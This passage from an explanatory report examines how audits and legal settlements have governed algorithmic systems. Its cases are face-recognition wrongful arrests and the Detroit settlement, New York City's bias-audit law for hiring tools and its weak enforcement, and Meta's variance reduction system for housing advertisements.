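Amazon's main objection to the second audit was that guessing someone's gender is a different task from matching a face to an identity. Wood (2019), in *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*, called the researchers' conclusions misleading for this reason. The tasks do differ, and an error rate for one doesn't necessarily hold for the other. But the standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms in 2019 and found a similar problem in matching. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

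Even if face recognition were equally accurate for everyone, groups that the police search for more often would suffer more false matches. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 police departments which found that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and subjected to face recognition searches.

Some objections also become stronger as the software improves. A more accurate program could reduce wrongful arrests, but it would be better at identifying everyone at a demonstration, so people worried about surveillance may have reason to fear it. For similar reasons, Raji and colleagues warned legislators against treating audits such as *Gender Shades* as proof that a system was safe to deploy. They pointed out that classifying people by gender can harm transgender people even when the software works as intended.

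The sellers limited or ended their sales of face recognition even after its accuracy had improved. In June 2020, during mass protests against racism in the United States, IBM left the market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until Congress had regulated the technology. Microsoft had by then almost closed the gap that the first audit found. The audits had helped campaigners make their case, and civil rights groups and members of Congress had cited them, but the timing suggests that the protests prompted the decisions.

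These moratoria restricted only three sellers, so police could still use other companies' products, as the later trial of Axon's cameras in Edmonton illustrates. A legislature can go further, as San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville had already done by banning their city agencies from using face recognition. Such a vote can settle the conflict between policing and privacy through a legitimate procedure, which measuring error rates cannot do.

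### Wrongful arrests and the Detroit settlement

In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed. Software had wrongly picked out his driver's licence photograph as a likely match for a man filmed in a watch shop in 2018.

Even a very accurate program can produce this kind of mistake. If it wrongly matched only one pair of strangers in a million, a search of ten million photographs would still turn up about ten false matches. The culprit may not be in the collection, in which case every match is an innocent person who looks like the culprit.

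Showing that person's photograph to a witness is a poor way to catch the error, because the witness may choose the lookalike for the same reason the software did. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls the result a "rigged lineup" and blames this procedure for every wrongful arrest involving the technology in Detroit. The organisation, a state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, helped represent Williams in a lawsuit against the city.

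Detroit settled in June 2024, paying Williams $300,000 and accepting new rules for its police. According to Bloomberg Law's *Facial Recognition Use Limited by Detroit Cops Due to Settlement* (2024), officers may not arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition match, or solely because a witness picked the person from a lineup held directly after one. They also may not assemble a lineup based on a match alone. The staff who run the searches must tell detectives, courts and lawyers about anything that made a result less reliable. MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* adds that the police must train officers in the technology's risks and audit every case since 2017 in which they used it to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court will oversee compliance for four years.

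These rules don't require better software, because they assume that it will sometimes be wrong and require independent evidence before a match can lead to an arrest. An inspector can check compliance with most of them from a case file. The court's oversight is important too, because Detroit had already tried writing its own policy. The police told WXYZ, a local television station, that they had created one specifically for face recognition after the Williams case, but they wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023 and then changed their rules again.

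It will be hard to show that the settlement has reduced harm. Only a handful of wrongful arrests in Detroit were known before it, so several years without another could be luck. The audit of old warrants might give a better idea of how many wrongful arrests there really were.

Williams welcomed the safeguards but told reporters that "what we would like for them to do is not use it at all", according to Insurance Journal's *Detroit to Pay $300K to Man Wrongfully Accused of Shoplifting* (2024). The *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024), from the ACLU, which represented him, describes the rules as the best in the country but calls any police use of the technology "deeply problematic". Both sides could accept the settlement because it regulated how the police used face recognition without deciding whether they should use it at all.

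### Police use in 2025 and 2026

Detroit's rules do not bind other police forces, and wrongful arrests have continued elsewhere. In July 2025 US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting four young children. She spent about six months in jail because of a mistaken match and is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counts more than a dozen such arrests in the United States in recent years. The true number is probably higher, since a case usually becomes known only if the victim finds out that the police used face recognition. Without knowing how many searches the police run, nobody can turn the count into an error rate or tell whether better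 software has lowered it. The software is still more reliable for some skin colours than for others, as Axon has acknowledged.

Several current disputes are about what officers did with a facial recognition match. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, explains that liability in a suit against the police in Reno, Nevada, depends on how the department trained its officers. A Kentucky case concerns a written policy that a detective allegedly ignored. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to his complaint, department policy already treated a match as only a lead.

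In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's suit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge found the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also declined, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects American officials from such suits. Osorio still has to prove his allegations, and police may still run face recognition searches. But if the ruling stands, a detective who ignores a policy like Florence's may have to answer for it in court, even in a city that has never signed a settlement.

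## New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools

Buolamwini and Gebru could test face analysis programs without asking permission, and bad publicity gave the companies a reason to fix them. Hiring software is much harder to examine from outside. Rejected applicants may not know that an employer used it, and only the employer knows how everyone else fared. New York City responded with Local Law 144, which requires employers to commission audits themselves. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms and publication of the results. The law is therefore a good test of whether audits need only legal backing to work.

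### What employers must do

The law applies to any "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the three main duties of an employer that uses one. The employer must have an independent auditor compare, every year, how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. It must post a summary of the latest audit on its website. It must tell candidates that it will use the tool, what the tool assesses, and how to ask for an alternative process.

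An inspector can easily check most of these duties, and the penalties are substantial on paper. Each violation after the first carries a fine of $500 to $1,500, and the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) treats each day of unlawful use as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe roughly $180,000 to $550,000.

The law's weak point is its definition of the tools it covers. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Suppose a bank's recruiters see a computer-generated score beside each application and also read the applicant's CV. If the bank holds that the score matters no more than the CV, it can conclude that the law does not apply, even if people with low scores hardly ever get an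 interview. The bank makes this judgement itself, and it has an interest in avoiding the audit.

### How an auditor computes an impact ratio

The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8.

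Under the "four-fifths rule", US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces many of the country's workplace civil rights laws, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and it is not the legal test for discrimination.

Local Law 144 does not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other passing mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 for women and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but someone has to invoke them. News reports in 2023 said the law made companies prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", which is much more than it requires.

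Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample, and compares those shares. This can produce a reassuring figure that has little to do with who gets the job. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 5 to 15, or 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues also criticise the audits for using measures that do not reflect how employers use the tools.

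An impact ratio also doesn't show whether the tool chose the right people. If the women who applied were better qualified on average than the men, equal selection rates could conceal discrimination against them. If the women were less qualified, a ratio below 0.8 might partly reflect that difference. Wright and colleagues avoid the law's own term, "bias audit", because the audits measure only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender. The law leaves out disability, age and pregnancy, which are also well-known grounds for discrimination at work. Earlier research cited by Gerchick and colleagues found that industry lobbying had influenced both this omission and the definition of a covered tool.

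### Why so few audits appeared

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published under the law by early November 2024. The work took six researchers hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register and employers posted audits in different parts of their websites, often where applicants would be unlikely to look. Some employers and auditors erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers could verify the data they had taken from it.

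They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about ten companies, or 2 per cent, of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of the Fortune 500 used software to track job applicants. The two figures are not directly comparable, since some tracking software only stores applications and some large companies may not hire in New York. But the gap is so wide that these exceptions are unlikely to explain all of it.

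It is still impossible to say how many employers broke the law. A company with no audit on its website may be ignoring its duty, or it may have decided that its recruiters do not rely on the tool enough for the law to apply. Wright and colleagues, who found only 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders cannot treat a missing audit as evidence of a violation, because only the company has the facts needed to tell which explanation is true.

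Other employers may have stopped using the tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had avoided them because of the law, although nobody was enforcing it. This is perhaps the clearest change in conduct that the law has produced, but it is unclear whether applicants gained. Human recruiters discriminate too, and an employer that returns to them no longer has to publish selection rates.

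### What a published audit can hide

The audits that employers did publish look reassuring. The 13 reports in Wright and colleagues' study contained 386 impact ratios, and 96 per cent of these were above 0.8. Most hiring tools may treat the groups fairly equally, or employers with bad results may not have published them, either because they decided that the law did not cover their tool or because they stopped using it. Readers cannot tell from the published audits which explanation is right, because the audits come only from companies that were willing to publish.

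Missing data is another problem, because applicants often decline to state their sex or race, and an auditor cannot put them in a group without that information. Gerchick and colleagues showed that many tools with apparently acceptable results could fall below the four-fifths threshold, depending on how the applicants with missing data had fared.

| Applicants | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio for women |
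|---|---|---|---|
| Those who stated their sex | 50 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.90 |
| Those who did not | 20 of 25 | 5 of 25 | Left out of the audit |
| Everyone | 70 of 125 | 50 of 125 | 0.71 |

The auditor in this example would report 0.90, although the true figure is 0.71. The numbers are deliberately extreme, and missing data could just as easily make a tool look worse than it is. Gerchick and colleagues show that the audits can fail to rule out a substantial disparity, which does not prove that the tools discriminated. But such an audit is a poor basis for telling applicants that a tool is fair. Audits are least informative about the smallest groups. A fifth of the ratios that Wright and colleagues collected had missing information, mainly for Indigenous people.

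Combining data can also conceal a disparity. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women who apply for engineering jobs, and 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women who apply for secretarial jobs. An auditor who combines the two groups of applicants will find that 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women advanced, for an impact ratio of 1. Gerchick and colleagues found that the audits often obscured how auditors had combined their data, and that some used "test data" in problematic ways.

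Auditors can produce a favorable result without lying, because they have to choose which data to use and how to group them, and some choices favor the client. Scholars have called doing this deliberately "discrimination-hacking", by analogy with scientists who try different analyses until one gives the result they want. Auditors who worked under the law told other researchers that they had trouble obtaining data and that the law's vagueness left room for this kind of selection.

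### What the State Comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025 and concluded that enforcement was "ineffective".

The department examined bias audits published by 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, as DLA Piper reports. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the employer had posted the results properly, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. A single company could account for several of the 17, so this does not mean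 that over half the companies were at fault.

The department and the Comptroller's staff had the same documents, so lack of access cannot explain the difference. The department had a formal workbook for such investigations but did not use it, and it did not consult the city's own technology office when deciding whether a company had broken the law. The 32 companies were also unusually cooperative, since researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had been able to find their audits. An employer that had published nothing was unlikely to attract the department's attention.

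The department relied mostly on complaints to discover violations, but its complaints system was unreliable. The Comptroller's staff tested it by calling 311, the city's telephone line for public services, and three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The percentage may rest on very few calls, since a software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, puts the total at 12, of which three went to the right place.

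Better call handling would solve only part of this problem. On its web page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites people to report employers that used a tool without the required audit. Applicants can do this only if they know that the employer used a tool. An employer that ignores the law, or decides that it does not apply, will probably not have sent them the notice that would have told them, so the worst offenders may receive the fewest complaints.

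The department found the lack of complaints reassuring. In June 2025 its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that it had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue its "education-first approach". When the Comptroller's findings came out, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it had hardly looked for any.

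The department's lack of preparation was not entirely its own fault. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) explained that the previous city administration had passed the law in its final month and given the department no new resources to enforce it. The department had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and Mayuga described the subject as "outside the scope of the agency". Passing an audit requirement takes much less time than hiring people who can recognise a bad audit, and New York had not hired them.

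### A model of proxy compliance

Audits can become paperwork even when the regulator is competent. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) set out a mathematical model in which this happens although everyone behaves rationally and the regulator acts on any evidence it receives. They use "proxy compliance" to mean that a company selling AI meets the visible requirement exactly but does less to reduce harm than would be best for society.

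The model has three stages. First, the vendor chooses how easy its product is to audit and how much to spend on making it less harmful. The customer then buys the product only if it meets a minimum standard of auditability, and decides how closely to monitor it. Finally, harm may occur, and the regulator can penalise the vendor only if usable evidence has been found.

The vendor has no reason to exceed the minimum standard, because making the product easier to audit costs money and increases the risk of a penalty. How much it spends on reducing harm depends on how likely anyone is to discover that harm. An employer that has trained its recruiters on one product and connected it to its other systems cannot easily switch to another, so it has little use for evidence of bias and monitors less. Bias is then less likely to be discovered, and the vendor can safely spend less on fairness.

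Burnat and Davidson express the vendor's choice in an equation, which in slightly simplified notation is:

e = (P / k) × (H + Δ)

Here *e* is mitigation, the amount by which the vendor reduces the probability of harm. *P* is the size of the penalty and *k* is the cost of mitigation. *H* is the vendor's exposure through its own documentation and the customer's monitoring, adjusted for the customer having less reason to monitor a safer product. *Δ* is the extra exposure from independent auditors whose access the vendor cannot control. The equation holds until mitigation has removed all the harm.

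In the worked example, a product has a 60 per cent chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing, and eliminating the harm would be best for society.

| Setting | Customer's monitoring | Mitigation | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is expensive, no independent audit | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Switching is cheaper, no independent audit | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Switching is cheaper, with independent audits | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0% |

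Making it easier to switch helps, but independent audits account for most of the reduction in harm. By the model's equation, audits would eliminate the harm in this example even if switching remained difficult, provided that *Δ* was at least about 0.42. The customer's monitoring drops to zero in the last row because no harm remains to monitor. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration. The direction of each effect is useful, but nobody should expect a real audit to abolish discrimination.

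In New York's case, the published bias audit is the model's visible minimum. Once a vendor has supplied its customers with an audit that satisfies the city, the law gives it no reason to make the tool any fairer. The law's penalties also make matters worse than in the model, where the vendor pays a penalty when its product causes harm and evidence of this emerges. Under Local Law 144, an employer pays a penalty for failing to publish an audit or send a notice, whatever its impact ratios are. The law therefore sets *P*, the penalty for harm, to zero. Because the equation multiplies by *P*, mitigation is also zero, and improving the auditors makes no difference.

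Employers and vendors have other reasons to avoid biased tools, since other laws prohibit discriminating against applicants and a low impact ratio is embarrassing. But these incentives can also discourage disclosure. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.5 for Black applicants may be giving evidence to anyone who wants to sue, while one that publishes nothing risks a fine only if the city notices. Employers with bad results therefore have a strong reason to conclude that the law does not cover their tools, whereas those with good results would willingly publish them.

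Burnat and Davidson identify four changes that would improve the outcome: independent audit rights, cheaper switching between vendors, reports of harmful incidents that go straight to the regulator, and liability for the harm itself. In hiring, liability might mean that an employer has to justify a low impact ratio or stop using the tool. Liability has the advantage of giving the vendor a reason to reduce harm even when auditors find the product difficult to inspect. It also requires someone to decide how low a ratio is too low. New York avoided that decision, while a court-supervised settlement made a similar one for Meta's housing advertisements.

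The model is theoretical, and it assumes that penalties follow once actionable evidence exists. The Comptroller's review shows that this assumption can fail too. Public websites already contained evidence of at least 17 potential violations, and the department missed nearly all of it. Giving auditors complete access to every hiring tool could still achieve little if nobody competent read their reports.

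### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Evidence that independent audits can reduce harm comes from outside AI. Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which already required many industrial plants to submit an annual environmental audit. The auditors whom the plants chose and paid greatly understated the pollution, and many of their false readings fell just below the legal limit.

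The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator and 473 plants over two years. They left about half the plants under the existing system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so an auditor could no longer win business by pleasing a plant. Other technicians repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

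Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard. The plants cut their pollution in response by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Plants were assigned to the new arrangement at random, so these results are much stronger evidence of cause and effect than anything available about Local Law 144. They also show a reduction in harm, or at least in emissions, which most studies of AI audits do not.

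The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. New York could try all of them. The city could maintain a list of qualified auditors, assign them to employers at random, collect a fixed fee, and recalculate a sample of the impact ratios from the original data. An auditor who chose flattering data would then gain nothing from the employer and might lose future work from the city.

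These changes would make New York's auditors more honest, but Gujarat had two other advantages. Plants there could not exempt themselves from the audit, whereas a New York employer can avoid one by deciding that its tool does not substantially assist its hiring decisions. Gujarat also had a legal limit on emissions, and the regulator could close a plant that seriously exceeded it. In New York, an employer whose auditor reported an impact ratio of 0.5 could post the result and keep using the tool. The experiment supports changing who selects and pays auditors, but mainly where their findings have consequences.

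### Enforcement under a new commissioner

After the Comptroller's review, the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that offers bias audits. The department agreed to give clearer instructions for complaints, train its staff, consult the city's technology office, and check more carefully whether employers had carried out their annual audits. It also said it would use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, which could help it question an employer's claim that the software plays only a minor part in hiring.

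But the department declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had identified. These refusals matter more than several of the promises, because if the department waits for complaints, it will mostly miss employers that never told applicants about the tool, and it will apply its better procedures to very few cases.

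The department made these commitments before Sam Levine became commissioner at the start of 2026 under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. Levine had previously run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer regulator. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reconsider how they complied with the city's rules. By then the department had secured more than $9.3 million in restitution that year, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Secures $9.3 Million for Workers* (2026). The other achievements the city emphasised concerned hotel fees, debt collection and paid time off.

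Levine's department is better equipped than Mayuga's was. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities. The law firm advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. Law firms have a commercial interest in making regulators sound alarming, but extra staff and analysts address the shortages Mayuga described. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's AI strategy also emphasises enforcing existing laws.

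It is unclear whether any employer has paid a penalty under Local Law 144. The Comptroller's staff found that the department rarely took enforcement action up to June 2025, and did not follow up to make sure companies corrected the problems. A few large, public fines might persuade other employers to publish audits, since the daily penalties add up quickly. But such fines might also lead more employers to decide that the law does not apply to them, unless the department starts to challenge those decisions.

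The New York City Council has ordered a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees, in *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*. The city has never collected the selection rates researchers would need to measure whether the audit law has reduced discrimination. They would need rates from employers that never published an audit as well as from those that did, and preferably from before July 2023.

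## The settlement over Meta's housing advertisements

In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to change how its advertising system worked and to meet targets for its housing advertisements. New York's hiring law sets no such targets, so an employer can publish a bad result and continue as before. Under the settlement, an outside reviewer would check Meta's results every four months, and a court could intervene if Meta missed its targets.

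### How an advertisement open to everyone reaches a skewed audience

An advertiser chooses who may see an advertisement, but Meta decides who does see it. Suppose the bank advertises mortgages to every adult in a city. Whenever one of them opens Facebook, Meta holds an instant auction among the advertisements that could fill the space. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

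total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Say the bank's bid is 10, its quality score is 0.02, and a rival advertisement has a total value of 0.14. If Meta estimates that a man has a 1.5 per cent chance of clicking, the bank's total is 10 × 0.015 + 0.02 = 0.17, and he sees the mortgage advertisement. If it estimates that a woman has a 1 per cent chance, the total is 10 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.12, and she sees the rival's. Fewer women than men then learn about the mortgage, even though nobody at the bank excluded women.

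Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues showed in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) that the content of a Facebook advertisement significantly affected who saw it, even with highly inclusive targeting. They bought and ran pairs of advertisements to separate the effect of Facebook's algorithms from that of the advertiser's choices. The advertiser's budget also affected who saw an advertisement, because some people cost more to reach than others.

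The skew can be large. When Imana and colleagues advertised a hair product stereotypically associated with Black women, 60 to 65 per cent of the displays went to Black users, although only half the people on their uploaded list were Black. This does little harm when the advertisement is for a hair product, but the same process could keep housing advertisements from the people landlords once openly excluded.

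### What Meta agreed to do

The US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019, over both ad targeting and ad delivery. That month it also settled a separate lawsuit with the National Fair Housing Alliance. Facebook removed targeting options related to traits such as race and sex from housing advertisements, and modified a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. Outside researchers later found that the modified tool, Special Ad Audience, still produced audiences biased by race and sex.

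The Justice Department sued in June 2022, in its first case about algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act, and filed a settlement the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act but a trivial sum for a company of its size. The other terms of the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) were more demanding:

- Meta had to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing by the end of 2022.
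- It had to keep its existing limits on targeting, and give the government 30 days to object before adding any new option.
- It had to build a "variance reduction system" (VRS) to bring the people who saw a housing advertisement closer to those who could have seen it, by sex and estimated race.

The settlement contained no numerical targets at first. Meta had to report to the government every month on its tests of the VRS, and the two sides had until mid-December to agree on targets. Without an agreement, the settlement would have lapsed at the end of the year and the lawsuit could have resumed. After a short extension of the deadline, they announced the targets on 9 January 2023. Their agreement extended the settlement to 27 June 2026.

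Waiting for test results made the targets less likely to be impossible or far too easy. But it probably also meant that the targets reflected what Meta's engineers could achieve rather than a judgement about how much discrimination is acceptable.

Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, but the government had to consent to the choice. This arrangement is better than New York's, where employers choose their own auditors, but less independent than the random assignment that worked in Gujarat. If Guidehouse could not verify compliance, Meta had to explain why and correct the problem. After two failures in a row, the government could begin a dispute that might end in court.

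### How the system measures and corrects a skew

The VRS begins with the eligible audience: everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. It weights these people by how many advertisements they saw. Suppose the eligible audience for the bank's mortgage advertisement is 1,000 women, who saw 60 advertisements each, and 1,000 men, who saw 40 each. Women received 60,000 of the 100,000 displays, so the system's target for women is 60 per cent of the mortgage advertisement's displays, although they are half the audience.

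Once enough people have seen the advertisement, the system compares each group's actual share with its eligible share. It adds up the differences, ignoring whether they are positive or negative, and halves the total. The result is the variance, roughly the share of displays that Meta would have to move from one group to another to remove the skew.

| Stage | Displays to women | Displays to men | Women's share | Variance |
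|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 displays | 450 | 550 | 45% | ½ × (15% + 15%) = 15% |
| After 2,000, with adjusted bids | 1,150 | 850 | 57.5% | ½ × (2.5% + 2.5%) = 2.5% |

To correct the skew, the VRS multiplies the bank's bid before the auction. In the earlier example, a multiplier of 1.5 would raise the mortgage's total value for the woman from 0.12 to 0.17, enough to beat the rival's 0.14. The software that chooses the adjustment receives a numerical summary of her as a user and the latest variance, but not her sex or race. It then predicts whether a higher or lower bid would reduce the skew. The system repeats the measurement and adjustment throughout the campaign.

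Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It has no data on their race, so it estimates race from surnames and postal areas using a standard method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It then adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy. For race, the variance covers four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and everyone else.

### What the reviewer reported

The targets specify what proportion of housing advertisements must have a variance of no more than 10 per cent, and what proportion no more than 5 per cent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024:

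| Measure | Variance limit | Target, at least 300 displays | Result | Target, over 1,000 displays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex | 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race | 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race | 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target by a few points. Guidehouse had also verified compliance for the first period, January to April 2023, and for the three periods in between. But the targets allow considerable skew. Among advertisements with more than 1,000 displays, 14.5 per cent still had a racial variance above 10 per cent.

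Guidehouse recalculated all eight results from totals that Meta had supplied for each advertisement, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. It also tested Meta's procedure on artificial data, which could reveal errors in the method. But it ran no advertisements of its own, and Imana and colleagues point out that this limited its ability to check whether the totals were right.

The estimates of race are another weakness. Guidehouse found that the results in the artificial data were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone to a group. Meta used a threshold of 50 per cent, which Guidehouse accepted as standard practice. Any threshold will misplace some people, such as a Black user with a common English surname who lives in a mostly white area. Meta could therefore balance delivery between the estimated groups while showing too few advertisements to Black users it counts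 as white.

### A test without Meta's help

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS by buying advertisements as ordinary customers. They ran each advertisement twice, once declared as housing, which switched the system on, and once undeclared. Because Meta may reject undeclared housing advertisements, they instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each copy had a budget of $20 for one day and an audience drawn from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women.

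They ran 36 pairs, 18 to measure variance by sex and 18 by race. Without the VRS, the racial variance was above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. The variance by sex needed less correction, since it was below 5 per cent in 15 of the 18 pairs even without the VRS.

These results somewhat overstate how well the VRS works. Imana and colleagues could not see the eligible shares that Meta uses, so they estimated them from the average audience of the advertisements that ran with the VRS on, and those advertisements were bound to be fairly close to their own average. But with the VRS on, advertisements for products as different as golf and hair care reached audiences of similar racial composition, which would be unlikely if it did nothing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the settlement changed how Meta delivers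 advertisements.

Advertisements with the VRS on reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average, and the price of reaching each thousand people rose by 12.02 per cent. In four of six pairs for the hair product, both groups compared saw less of the advertisement. Fairness researchers call this "levelling down", where the gap closes because the better-served group loses while the other gains nothing. A landlord may not mind paying about 12 per cent more, but a housing charity with a fixed budget would reach fewer tenants.

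Meta could probably avoid much of this cost. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an advertisement's budget, and reached more people in every group at a lower price than the VRS did. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, suggests the larger change of asking users whether they want to see advertisements for economic opportunities, instead of relying on Meta's guesses about relevance. A tenant looking for a flat could then ask to see housing advertisements, regardless of what people of the same race or sex usually click on.

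### Displays, people and homes

The targets are based on how many times an advertisement is shown, not how many people see it. Imana and colleagues observe that an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced between the sexes. Nobody has shown that Meta delivers advertisements this way, but meeting the targets would not rule it out.

The targets also give every advertisement above the minimum size equal weight, although a few large campaigns account for most displays. Meta could meet the racial target while leaving the largest 19 per cent of advertisements uncorrected. In a sample of 32,867 political advertisements, which Imana and colleagues used as a stand-in, the largest 19 per cent received 78.9 per cent of all displays. There is no evidence that Meta exploited this, and Guidehouse could have checked because it had the number of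 displays for each advertisement. Separate targets for large campaigns would fix the problem.

The VRS compares the actual audience with the one the advertiser selected, so it does not correct a skewed selection. Meta requires housing advertisers to target an area with a radius of at least 15 miles, but if a landlord chooses an area where nearly everyone is white, the VRS will steer the ad toward a nearly all-white audience. Fairness can be defined in other ways, and the definitions can conflict, as Amsterdam found when it tried to build a fair welfare algorithm.

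More importantly, the targets cover only who sees the advertisements. A Black family may see an advertisement for a flat and still be refused by the landlord, or be unable to afford the deposit. The compliance reports contain no information about who applied for, rented or bought a home. People can't apply for a flat they have never heard of, so fairer delivery plausibly helps, but the size of the benefit is unknown. The evidence that the settlement reduced harm is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it changed Meta's system.

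### Advertisements outside the agreement

Meta promised more than the settlement required. In *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* (2022), the company said it would also use the VRS for employment and credit advertisements. It named age among the traits it would cover, whereas the settlement's targets cover only sex and estimated race. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, announced that Meta had extended the VRS to employment and credit advertisements in the United States that October.

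The voluntary version seems much weaker. Imana and colleagues reran their hair-product advertisement, declaring it under employment or credit instead of housing.

| How the researchers declared the advertisement | Share of displays to Black users |
|---|---|
| Housing, with binding targets | 43–44% |
| Employment or credit, with no published targets | 55–60% |
| Undeclared, without the VRS | 60–65% |

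The variance for employment and credit advertisements stayed above the 10 per cent limit that applies to most housing advertisements. The test covered a single product and three audiences, so the figures may not hold generally. But Meta had the same technology available in each case, and it corrected the skew properly only where it had agreed to targets that someone would check. For the bank, a mortgage counts as housing under the settlement, while an ordinary personal loan would fall under the weaker arrangement for credit.

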